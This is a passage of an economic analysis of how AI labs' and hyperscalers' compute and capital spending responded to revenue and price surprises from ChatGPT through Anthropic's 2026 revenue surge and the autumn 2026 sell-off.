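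Alphabet kept its planned capital expenditure about flat but changed what it would buy. In Alphabet's *2022 Q3 Earnings Call* (2022), five weeks before ChatGPT, managers discussed slower hiring and advertisers pulling back, and gave no capital expenditure figure for 2023. By Alphabet's *2022 Q4 Earnings Call* (2023), the company planned to spend more on technical infrastructure and much less on offices. When an analyst asked how AI would affect capital expenditure, Ruth Porat, then the finance chief, said the extra infrastructure was "not just for AI" and would also support the cloud business.

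Alphabet first linked an upward revision to AI on April 25, in its *2023 Q1 Earnings Call* (2023). Porat raised the spending forecast from "in line" to "modestly higher", called AI a key component, and expected the pace of building and server purchases to increase throughout the year. Neither phrase is a number, so we can't tell how large the revision was.

Microsoft had even less to revise, because it gave guidance only for the next quarter. In October 2022 it expected quarterly spending to rise from $6.6 billion, and attributed its data-centre investment to customer demand. In January 2023 it repeated the forecast of an increase almost word for word, adding "including AI opportunities" to its description of that demand. In April it forecast a material increase, driven by AI infrastructure for its Azure cloud service. Quarterly spending reached $10.7 billion by June.

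ChatGPT was also less of a surprise to Microsoft than to the public. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts in January 2023 that the company had spent the previous three and a half to four years building training supercomputers and the systems to run AI models. Microsoft had seen OpenAI's technology develop from the inside, so in December 2022 it mostly learned how many people wanted to use it.

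The five firms' capital expenditure was roughly flat in 2023 and rose by about half in 2024. Wachter and Wachter treat 2024 as the start of the boom. In 2023, Amazon and Meta together spent $14 billion less than the year before, a fall of 15 percent, but Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle together spent $9 billion more, a rise of 15 percent. Oracle accounted for $4 billion of that increase, but its spending fell the following year. Microsoft's 2023 financial year began in July 2022, so five of its twelve months came before ChatGPT.

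Amazon's pandemic-era building ended, while Meta adopted cheaper designs and cut costs generally. These reductions were large enough to hide a sizeable rise in AI spending, so the flat total doesn't show that the hyperscalers ignored ChatGPT for a year. High interest rates and weak advertising also held spending down.

Nvidia's results are a clearer sign of AI demand because the company sells most AI chips and its revenue doesn't include spending on warehouses. On May 24, 2023, it forecast revenue of about $11 billion for the current quarter. It had just reported $7.2 billion for the previous quarter, and analysts had expected little change. The extra $3.8 billion was about a tenth of the five hyperscalers' total quarterly capital spending, so it could easily be hard to see in their totals. Some of Nvidia's sales also went to other customers, including the labs' smaller cloud suppliers. Still,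 Nvidia's forecast and the April guidance from Alphabet and Microsoft suggest that buyers began to respond within about six months of ChatGPT's release.

Construction caused part of the remaining delay. Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* argues that early training clusters fitted into existing data centres, but the next generation needed new buildings that took 18 to 24 months to construct. Companies can order chips long before such buildings open but can't install them until then, so some of the response to ChatGPT had to appear in 2024 and 2025 spending.

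Caution about revenue may also have contributed. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of only $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, yet the five firms raised their annual spending by $76 billion that year, or 36 times as much. Revenue already earned can't explain that increase. The companies must have been acting on what they expected AI to earn, on fear of falling behind one another, or on demand from many customers besides the two labs. ChatGPT changed all three at once, so even a perfect record of the hyperscalers' plans would not have been enough to estimate ε.

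### Reasoning models and compute used while answering

OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem at length before answering. Earlier models could be asked to explain their steps, but o1 learned through reinforcement learning to check its work and try another approach when the first one failed. Its results improved with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that the cost of high-quality answers remains significant even as tokens get cheaper, because customers respond to lower prices by asking for deeper reasoning.

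Reasoning models such as o1 use extra compute for each answer. At launch, o1 cost $60 per million output tokens, including the hidden tokens it used for thinking, compared with $10 for OpenAI's standard model, GPT-4o. If an answer took 500 tokens from GPT-4o and ten times as many from o1, the cost rose from half a cent to 30 cents. Few customers would pay 60 times as much for an email, but many might for a difficult programming task.

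Reasoning models move some of a lab's demand for compute from training to serving customers. They also link compute more closely to revenue, because customers pay more for longer chains of reasoning. A forecaster might therefore expect them to raise both ε and φ, in addition to any effect on the level of spending.

It is much harder to find a company that changed its plans because of o1. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all reported results between October 29 and 31, 2024, about seven weeks after o1's release. All four expected spending to rise further, and none appears to have named o1 as a reason. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors in November that the computing models do while answering was a new source of demand, but he was describing demand for his own company's product.

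Spending had also been climbing quickly before the release. Sequoia Capital put big technology companies' annualised capital expenditure at $229 billion in the summer of 2024, up from $138 billion a year earlier. Its case for further building then rested on the size of training runs, with the next models expected to use up to 300,000 chips. After o1, companies had a second use for the same buildings, so they could respond to reasoning models by changing how they used the capacity already on order, without changing the total. Data on how labs divide their compute could reveal that kind of response, but capital expenditure guidance can't.

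The surprise also has no clear date. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September and the full version in December, then announced a stronger successor, o3, on December 20. The hyperscalers gave their next full round of guidance in January and February 2025, after DeepSeek had released its own reasoning model.

### DeepSeek and the price of capability

The DeepSeek-V3 technical report, published in late December 2024, estimated the cost of one training run at $5.576 million. The figure covers 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries and the purchase price of DeepSeek's own chips, so developing such a model from nothing would cost far more.

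DeepSeek released R1, its reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025, and reported scores similar to o1's on tests of mathematics and programming. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, about 1/27 of o1's prices of $15 and $60.

A week later, on January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, cutting its market value by about $589 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Investors who sold seem to have reasoned that if good models needed so much less computing, demand for chips would fall.

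Prices had been falling quickly for years, however, so only part of DeepSeek's discount was new. *Prices Tumble* reports that OpenAI cut its prices per token by nearly 90 percent between March 2023 and November 2024. Epoch AI found even faster declines among models of equal performance. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and for other milestones, the annual decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

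These rates give a rough estimate of how surprising R1's price was. At 40-fold a year, the price of o1's level of performance should have fallen about 3.7-fold in the roughly four months between the o1 preview and R1. It fell 27-fold, so R1 cost about one-seventh of what the trend implied. With Epoch AI's slowest and fastest rates, the gap between the actual and expected price is about 12-fold and 2.4-fold, respectively.

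The hyperscalers' guidance fell on both sides of the stock market's reaction:

| Company | Before January 27, 2025 | After January 27, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | January 3: about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025 | January 29: each of the next two quarters similar to the $22.6 billion just reported |
| Meta | January 24: $60–65 billion for 2025 | January 29: unchanged |
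| Alphabet | October 29, 2024: growth in 2025, probably at a slower rate than in 2024 | February 4: about $75 billion for 2025 |
| Amazon | October 31, 2024: more in 2025 than in 2024 | February 6: about $105 billion for 2025, at the previous quarter's pace |

Two of the four plans are poor evidence that cheap AI made companies spend more, though commentators sometimes cite all four as proof. Microsoft announced its plan before R1 was released. Meta announced its plan four days after the release, before Nvidia's shares fell, and a company doesn't settle a $60 billion budget in four days. When the two companies reported earnings on January 29, they kept their current plans, though Microsoft expected its spending to grow more slowly in its next financial year. Zuckerberg said it was too early to know what DeepSeek meant for capital expenditure.

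Alphabet and Amazon announced their figures after the shock, but neither had published an earlier figure for comparison. Alphabet's $75 billion surprised analysts, who had expected a little under $60 billion, but it was not necessarily a change of plan. It implied growth of about 42 percent, which fits Alphabet's statement in October that spending would probably grow more slowly than in 2024, when it rose 66 percent.

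In the same weeks, OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate project (January 21), which gave every rival a reason to build more. R1 suggested that models could use less compute per answer, but it also showed that a second lab could improve a model's answers by giving it longer to think, which strengthened the case for using more.

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised their plans later in the year and spent $295 billion in 2025, about a fifth more than the roughly $242 billion they had forecast by early February. Alphabet attributed its July increase to demand for cloud services. DeepSeek's prices may have contributed to that demand, but so may other events in the six months before the increase.

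### When cheaper AI raises spending

ChatGPT raised expectations of what AI could earn. DeepSeek instead lowered the cost of a given level of capability, which can increase or reduce spending because customers pay less for each use but use more.

The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, η, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Total spending is price multiplied by use, so a one percent price cut lowers spending by (1 − η) percent. Spending therefore falls if η is below 1, stays the same if η is exactly 1, and rises if η exceeds 1.

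For large changes with a constant η, spending is multiplied by

(new price / old price)^(1 − η).

Suppose customers spend $10 billion a year on AI and the price falls by 90 percent. With η = 0.5, they use about 3.2 times as much, and spending falls to $3.2 billion. With η = 1.5, they use about 32 times as much, and spending rises to $32 billion.

Economists call the second case the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. Here the resource is compute. If a model needs a tenth of the compute per answer and the price falls in proportion, total compute use rises only if customers ask for more than ten times as many answers, which again requires η above 1. A rise in the number of tokens isn't enough, since the number of tokens would more than triple even if η were 0.5.

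In the two-equation loop, such a price cut is part of v, which covers the causes of revenue other than AI spending. If η is 1.1 and the price halves, AI revenue rises by about 7 percent, and with ε = 0.5 the labs then raise their spending by about 3.5 percent before any further feedback. If η is 0.9, revenue and spending instead fall by about the same percentages. ε is 0.5 in both cases, but a forecaster who ignored η could mistake the fall in spending after a price cut for evidence that ε was negative.

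Training needs a separate calculation. When a lab can train a given model for a tenth of the cost, it can save the money or train a much better model for the old budget. Its choice depends on how much revenue a better model would bring in, which is hard to predict from customers' sensitivity to token prices.

### Whether DeepSeek showed η above 1

Some papers assume a high η. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) describes the immediate effect of DeepSeek's release as "an explosion of demand", but the figures it gives alongside the claim show the share of AI's electricity used for running models rising from a third in 2023 to 60 or 70 percent in 2024, before the release. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) also predicts that demand for running AI models will be elastic (η above 1), but doesn't estimate it. Nadella and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made similar arguments while defending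 very large investments. Nadella invoked the Jevons paradox as Nvidia's shares fell, and Jassy told investors that cheaper computing had usually led customers to spend more in total.

The guidance itself can yield a value for η if one assumes that nothing else changed and that the sevenfold price surprise reached the whole market:

| Evidence | Change in expected spending | Implied η |
| --- | --- | --- |
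| Nvidia's one-day fall, taken as a fall in expected chip sales | −17% | 0.9 |
| Meta's unchanged plan | 0% | 1.0 |
| Alphabet's plan compared with analysts' forecasts | about +27% | 1.1 |

The three values are close because a sevenfold price change is so large that dividing any ordinary revision in spending by it gives an η near 1. Whether η falls just above or just below 1 then depends on small changes in spending, which Stargate, the state of the cloud business or an analyst's poor forecast could easily have caused. Nvidia's share price also reflects its profit margins and competition, not just the number of chips it will sell.

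The assumption about prices is weaker still. Most customers didn't switch to DeepSeek, and other labs didn't cut their prices 27-fold to match. Demirer and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, and found that a proprietary model's price generally stayed constant throughout its life. In 2025, the average price customers paid stayed near $1 per million input tokens and moved between about $2 and $4 per million output tokens.

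Customers took much of the benefit by switching to better models. In January 2025, the median token on OpenRouter came from a model that scored about 0.30 on an intelligence index, and by the end of the year it came from one that scored 0.44. So the price per token hardly changed, while the price of a given level of intelligence fell sharply. An estimate of η therefore depends heavily on which of the two prices it uses.

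There is also little sign that use surged immediately. Demirer and colleagues found that total use on OpenRouter generally stayed close to its trend after major releases, except after the release of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash, released on February 5, 2025, seemed to bring in new use without displacing other models, though. But OpenRouter mainly serves developers, and its data would not show a surge among users of DeepSeek's free app.

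The same paper provides the most direct estimate of η. Demirer and colleagues compared daily use of the same open models across providers charging different prices. This removes the main difficulty in such work, which is that better models tend to have both higher prices and more users. Ignoring differences between models gives an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing only providers of the same model raises it to 1.08, and also allowing for lasting differences between providers gives 1.11.

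An elasticity of 1.11 would mean that a tenfold price cut raises spending by 29 percent. But the standard error is 0.22, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. A tenfold price cut would halve spending at the bottom of that range and more than triple it at the top.

The figure for the whole market is probably lower. When one provider cuts its price, it takes customers from other providers of the same model and also attracts new use, but only the new use counts towards the market's η. OpenRouter also sends some requests to cheaper providers automatically, which makes customers look more sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues therefore interpret their results as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They leave open the possibility of a larger effect over several years, because firms take time to decide where to use AI.

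*State of AI* (Aubakirova and colleagues, 2026) also used OpenRouter data and found a far smaller number. Across all models, a 10 percent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, or an η of about 0.06. But this compares models that differ in quality as well as price. Claude Sonnet 4 cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash and was still used more, presumably because it was better at valuable work such as programming. This suggests that quality matters more than price when people choose a model. It doesn't predict what would happen if every model became cheaper, and the paper makes no causal claim. It also describes signs of a Jevons effect among cheap, capable models.

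The best argument for a high η comes from the longer record. The labs' combined run rate rose from $6.5 billion to $30 billion during 2025 while the price of a given level of capability kept falling. If nothing else affected demand, η would be about 1.4 for a 40-fold fall in that price, 1.7 for a ninefold fall and 1.2 for a 900-fold fall.

All three estimates exceed 1 because spending rose while prices fell. The calculation attributes every new customer to lower prices, including those who came because models could do things that had been impossible the year before. If better models and the gradual spread of AI would have raised revenue 4.6-fold at constant prices, the same figures give an η of 1. If they would have raised it more, η was below 1 and falling prices slowed revenue growth.

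Later data are also inconclusive. Fortune (2026) reports that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, and that the heaviest spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August. That suggests an η below 1, but part of the price drop came from customers moving to cheaper models. Citadel Securities' *Global Macro Strategy Tokenomics* describes a similar shift and argues that lower costs can still increase demand for AI infrastructure.

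## Coding agents, the revenue surge of 2026 and the autumn sell-off

AI's largest revenue surprise so far came from coding agents, systems that write, run and correct software over many steps with little supervision. You and Bye suggest that these agents crossed a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. They compare the result to the launch of ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue reportedly rose from $28 million in 2022 to $1 billion a year in 2023, then slowed to threefold growth in 2024. Growth in revenue from coding agents may slow in the same way, unless later models cross further thresholds, such as taking on large projects or automating office work outside programming.

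A threshold of this kind makes β unstable. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 14 points a year both before and after Opus 4.5, but the two labs' combined run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. Each index point therefore corresponded to a rise in log revenue of about 0.11 in 2025 and 0.14 in 2026. The part of β that runs through revenue would have grown by about 30 percent in a year even if ε had stayed the same.

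### How far demand exceeded Anthropic's plans

Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the company's later announcements of $14 billion on February 12, 2026, and more than $30 billion on April 6. The run rate had reached $65 billion by the end of July, according to Bloomberg reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

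At Anthropic's developer conference in May, chief executive Dario Amodei said the company had tried to plan for "a world of 10x growth per year" and instead saw 80x, according to VentureBeat. The second figure is annualised, since revenue that triples in one quarter would grow about 80-fold in a year at the same rate. Anthropic had planned for anything from a little growth up to tenfold, according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth*. The forecast it had shown investors was for fourfold growth or less.

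The size of the surprise depends on which of these plans one uses. A run rate growing steadily at tenfold a year from $9 billion would have reached about $16 billion by the end of March, $34 billion by the end of July and $61 billion by the end of October. Anthropic actually reached about $30 billion, $65 billion and $81 billion, so it went from nearly double that path to about a third above it. If it keeps growing at its August-to-October pace of about 8 percent a month, it will finish the year near $94 billion, slightly above the $90 billion on the tenfold path and about 2.6 times the $36 billion that fourfold growth would produce. Compared with the top of the range, then, the surprise was mainly that the revenue came early.

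Anthropic could not add compute as fast as demand grew. In April, Axios reported that paying customers were running into usage limits and outages. When Anthropic capped use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own limits. Some of the demand for Claude therefore never became revenue, at least for Anthropic, and the revenue Anthropic did earn depended partly on how much compute it could get. This dependence is the return effect, φ, so the episode is a less clean test of ε than it appears.

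The shortage followed from a deliberate choice. Amodei had said that a lab that bought too much compute could go bankrupt if demand fell short, and that there was "no hedge on earth" against this. He signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much. A lab that thinks this way orders less compute than its expected revenue would justify, and has to buy more when the revenue arrives.

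### What Anthropic bought, and when

Most of Anthropic's large deals came after the surge had begun:

| Date | Supplier | What Anthropic agreed to buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 18, 2025 | Microsoft | $30 billion of cloud services |
| April 6, 2026 | Google and Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts of Google's AI chips, 2027 to 2031 |
| April 20, 2026 | Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years, for up to 5 gigawatts |
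| May 2026 | SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 |
| From about September 30, 2026 | Partners in "Anthropic Direct" | $125.2 billion of rent over five-year leases |
| By October 2026 | SpaceX, after several enlargements | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |

The dates of the first three deals come from AllMind, and the sizes of the Google and Amazon deals come from InterCapital, an investment site. Forlini gives the Anthropic Direct and final SpaceX sums from the company's filing. Anthropic gave no price for the Google agreement in April, but according to Rijo, its commitment to Google's cloud was $114.5 billion in the filing of October 26 and $121.3 billion a week later. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes the rush of deals to unexpected demand for Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Cowork.

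Not every deal after January was a reaction to the surprise. An agreement for several gigawatts of chips probably takes months to negotiate, so talks for the April deals may well have begun while Anthropic was still planning for slower growth. The SpaceX rental is the clearest reaction, because Amodei attributed the compute difficulties to the unexpected growth. Fortune (2026) reports that those difficulties forced Anthropic to partner with SpaceX, whose AI arm, xAI, is a rival.

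The contract grew quickly. SpaceX's filing implied payments of at least $42.5 billion, and by late September the ceiling in Anthropic's draft was $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). A month later it was $120.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) shows from the two companies' filings that the monthly bill rises from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. That is about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter rate.

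Anthropic first rented existing capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes as all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, and part of Colossus 2. SpaceX told investors that the deal let it earn money from idle capacity. Anthropic's compute spending therefore jumped without any increase in the world's stock of chips. This counts as a fast response to revenue in a forecast of what Anthropic can train, but world compute responds only when SpaceX or another company builds more, as xAI is now doing at Colossus 2.

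In the table below, the compute path assumes fourfold yearly growth from the $4.4 billion Anthropic spent in the first nine months of 2025. The revenue paths start from the $9 billion run rate. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Quarter of 2026 | Compute spending | Compute on the fourfold path | Revenue | Revenue at fourfold growth | Revenue at tenfold growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
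| First | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Second | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| Third | 9.9 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

Spending was below its path in the first quarter, on it in the second, and 24 percent above it in the third. Third-quarter revenue was 3.2 times what it would have been with fourfold growth and 1.8 times what it would have been with tenfold growth. Dividing the logarithm of the spending ratio by the logarithm of the revenue ratio gives a response of about 0.2 relative to fourfold growth and 0.4 relative to tenfold growth. Over the full nine months the response was below 0.1, so most of it came after a delay of one or two quarters.

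Even that may mostly reflect higher prices. If the $5.0 billion of short-term compute cost twice the usual rate, Anthropic would have paid about $7.4 billion in total for the same machines under ordinary contracts, which is below the fourfold path. By September the surprise had raised Anthropic's spending, but perhaps had not yet given it more compute than it would have bought anyway. This calculation assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have kept to the fourfold path.

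### OpenAI bought first

OpenAI had taken the opposite risk by signing many of the contracts for its 2026 compute before anyone knew how well coding agents would sell. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure.

In December 2025 Amodei complained that some players were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless risks, and in February he said that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than some others. Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes OpenAI's reply, an April memo to investors with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". OpenAI said it had identified more than 8 gigawatts of capacity and planned to have 30 by 2030. It put its own capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.9 gigawatts and Anthropic's at 1.4. It expected Anthropic to have 7 or 8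 gigawatts by the end of 2027, while its internal forecast for its own capacity that year was in the "low double-digit" gigawatts.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, despite having less compute, in the same month that Kim concluded that OpenAI's bet looked prescient and that its extra capacity could bring in much more revenue than Anthropic would earn. Anthropic has stayed well ahead so far. Spare capacity let OpenAI offer more generous limits while Anthropic was rationing, but this helps little unless customers prefer the product.

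Users' preferences can also change quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, to about the same rate as OpenAI's. Mowshowitz suggests that users disliked some of Anthropic's new models, that OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and that business use may dip in the summer. Anthropic's unusually high ratio of spending growth to revenue growth that quarter therefore coincided with weakening demand.

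It is hard to fit one ε to both labs. In 2026, OpenAI's compute spending is likely to grow threefold and its revenue about 2.7-fold, which gives a growth ratio of 1.1. Anthropic's ratio over the first nine months was 0.56. If Anthropic spends about $12 billion on compute in the fourth quarter, the pooled ratio for the two companies will be roughly 0.8. But OpenAI fixed much of its 2026 spending before it had earned any 2026 revenue, so its ratio mostly measures how accurate its forecast was. If its revenue had been 20 percent lower, its compute spending would probably have been almost the same and the ratio higher.

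The pooled number also changes when customers switch labs. Suppose businesses move $10 billion a year of spending from OpenAI to Anthropic. Combined revenue doesn't change, but total compute spending rises because Anthropic rents more compute while OpenAI still has to pay for what it ordered. No value of ε can describe a rise in compute spending when revenue hasn't changed.

A better description separates what a lab expected from what surprised it:

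s = εrᵉ + δ(r − rᵉ) + u

Here rᵉ is the log revenue that the lab expected when it placed its main orders, perhaps a year or two earlier, and δ is the response within the same period to the difference between actual and expected revenue. For Anthropic, δ was below 0.1 over the first nine months of 2026 and perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 in the third quarter. For OpenAI it was probably close to zero. These estimates don't measure ε, which governs how a lab plans when it has time to do so. Over several years, labs build a revenue surprise into their expectations, so long-range forecasting requires ε, while forecasting the next two or three quarters mostly requires δ.

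### Revised guidance for 2026 and 2027

The hyperscalers gave guidance for 2026 in January and February, before Anthropic's surge became public. Later revisions therefore allow something like the before-and-after comparison that failed for ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The January, July and October figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The June figures are midpoints that Wachter and Wachter collected after the spring earnings reports. Figures are in billions of dollars.

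| Company | January | June | July | October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 (analysts) | 175 | 170 |
| Total, using midpoints | 645 | 690 | 733 | 730 |

Most of the apparent increase in the spring comes from Microsoft, which had given no annual figure in January, so the increase may only reflect a better estimate. Without Microsoft, the total rose 2 percent between January and June and 8 percent between June and July, then barely changed. Amazon and Alphabet each added about $20 billion in July, more than three months after Anthropic's $30 billion run rate became public.

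These revisions give a rough estimate of how strongly investment responded to the revenue surprise. Before the surge, OpenAI was budgeting for about $29 billion of revenue in 2026 and Anthropic for at most $18 billion, or $47 billion together. They are now on course for about $88 billion, 87 percent more than budgeted. Guidance from the three companies other than Microsoft rose by about 10 percent between January and July, which implies a response of 0.16. Including Microsoft's estimate raises this to 0.20.

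The true response could be higher or lower than 0.16 to 0.20. The two labs are only part of the hyperscalers' AI business, and revenue from other customers may have surprised them less, which would make the response to total AI revenue larger. More expensive components accounted for part of Meta's increase, so the response would be smaller if measured in machines. Most importantly, a company that learns in April that it needs more data centres can't open many of them by December, so the estimate, like δ for the labs, measures what firms could change within the year.

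Plans for 2027 should show more, but a proper comparison needs two numerical plans for that year, and no company appears to have given even one. In late October Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet still expected a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion. Wachter and Wachter's estimates from June add up to $985 billion for the same four, so Fitzgerald's guess doesn't show that plans for 2027 rose over the summer.

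### The autumn sell-off

Technology shares were already falling before the October earnings reports. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports that on October 22 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, had its steepest one-day drop since June. A week later, Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent, their worst day ever, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). The Nasdaq's steepest fall of the sell-off came on November 5, when it lost 5.5 percent and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web.

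The October reports contained no clear bad news about demand for AI. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, but investors worried that its search revenue had grown 12 percent, below the 15 percent analysts expected, and that capital spending had pushed Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash left after such spending) below zero. Amazon's advertising business also missed forecasts. Microsoft beat forecasts, its Azure cloud revenue grew 48 percent, and its shares rose about 4 percent. Reuters attributed the November fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction.

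The four companies' plans hardly changed in those October reports. Amazon and Alphabet held their 2026 guidance, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Only Microsoft cut its planned spending, by $5 billion, which it attributed to other companies delivering capacity late. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply. Late deliveries usually move spending into the next year, so this cut is not evidence that Microsoft wanted to spend less on AI.

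These reports can't show a response to the sell-off, because most of them came before the worst of it. Alphabet's guidance was part of the news that sent its shares down 13 percent. By then the companies also had only two months left to change their 2026 spending. The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, and most of the machines they planned to install by December were on order. The hyperscalers normally give their next guidance in late January and February, and it will be the first they set after the November fall.

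Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose by almost $7 billion in the week between the company's two filings, and its total commitments rose again, slightly, in November. It also raised a very large sum from new shareholders that month, so falling share prices elsewhere did not cut off its funding.

OpenAI's flat run rate is the closest thing to a real shortfall in AI revenue, but it is too small and too recent to be useful. The run rate grew by about 10 percent a month between January and September 2026, so two months without growth leave it about 17 percent below that path. If OpenAI responded at once with an elasticity of 0.5, its compute spending would fall 9 percent below plan, or about $4.5 billion a year on a budget of $50 billion. The combined 2026 guidance of the four hyperscalers has a range of $20 billion, more than four times as much, so even a full and immediate response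 by OpenAI would be undetectable in it. OpenAI also doesn't publish quarterly compute accounts that would show the response directly.

A few weeks of falling share prices and one lab's slow autumn provide almost no evidence of how much AI investment would fall if capability gains or revenue disappointed. The largest companies did not panic and cancel their 2026 plans at the first sign of trouble, but few forecasters had assumed they would.

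### Whether spending falls as easily as it rises

The evidence from 2026 mostly shows spending rising after good news, and ε may differ after bad news. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud purchases and owes much of it regardless of how much its customers use. But about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by consumption, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

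If contracts keep spending up after revenue has fallen, short booms have lasting effects on spending. Suppose the response is 0.5 when revenue rises and 0.1 when it falls. If revenue grows by 50 percent and then returns to its starting level, spending rises by 22 percent and then falls by 4 percent, ending 18 percent higher than it began. With a single ε, spending would return to its starting level. The difference should fade as contracts expire, but some of Anthropic's run for as long as 20 years.

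However, the compute that Anthropic bought most hurriedly, from SpaceX, is also the easiest to give up. After an initial period, either side can end the SpaceX agreements with 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that the first could end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. Their report *Anthropic, Amended* (2026) puts Anthropic's expected payments under its longer-term commitments at about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. The SpaceX agreements would cost about $37 billion a year at the full rate, so if demand collapsed, Anthropic could cut close to half of its contracted near-term compute bill within months. A further $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or on rights to terminate, but only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027.

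Anthropic has enough cash that it could keep paying through a long slump, but OpenAI depends on new money from investors. If a fall in revenue frightened those investors, OpenAI might have to cut spending by a larger percentage than its revenue had fallen, and its spending would then respond more strongly to falling revenue than to rising revenue. The hyperscalers are in between. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, but Meta's cuts in 2023 show that a large company can reduce its plans within months when it wants to.

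Even a cancellation of the SpaceX agreements would be ambiguous evidence. Anthropic already intends to replace its expensive short-term compute with its own cheaper capacity, so it could give notice in January while its revenue was still growing. SpaceX could also give notice if it wanted the chips for its own models. In either case, Anthropic's compute spending might fall sharply for a quarter or two, and a regression on quarterly data would attribute the fall to changes in revenue at the time.

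## Construction delays, supply limits and financing

Microsoft expected more than $50 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 but recorded $45.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). The Chinese financial site 金融界 explains in *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) that some suppliers' contracts for AI chip capacity had slipped into the first half of 2027, when Microsoft expects its spending to speed up.

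Wanted spending is what a company would spend if suppliers could deliver immediately at usual prices. Recorded spending can fall short of it because construction takes time, suppliers have no spare capacity, or the company can't raise the money.

### From decision to full use

Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt project that will house some of Anthropic's chips, follows the usual order of events. As Epoch AI describes it, the developer TeraWulf supplied a site with access to power, and its project companies borrowed $3.2 billion before construction began. When a building is ready, the cloud company Fluidstack starts paying rent on a ten-year lease, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. A separate company borrows to buy racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's compute spending therefore rises only near the end of this sequence. The hyperscalers' capital expenditure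 doesn't include the cost of the buildings, because TeraWulf isn't a hyperscaler.

The durations below are mostly estimates that Epoch AI published in 2025:

| Step | Typical duration | Where the money appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Site, permits and power | Months if a grid connection exists; 2 to 6 years for a large new US power plant | Mostly in commitments |
| Building | 1 to 2 years, or up to 3 for a very large site | Owner's capital expenditure, as work proceeds |
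| Chip orders | About half a year | Commitments at first, then capital expenditure on delivery |
| Installation | Weeks to 3 months | Little further spending |
| Use | Years | Lab's compute spending and owner's revenue |

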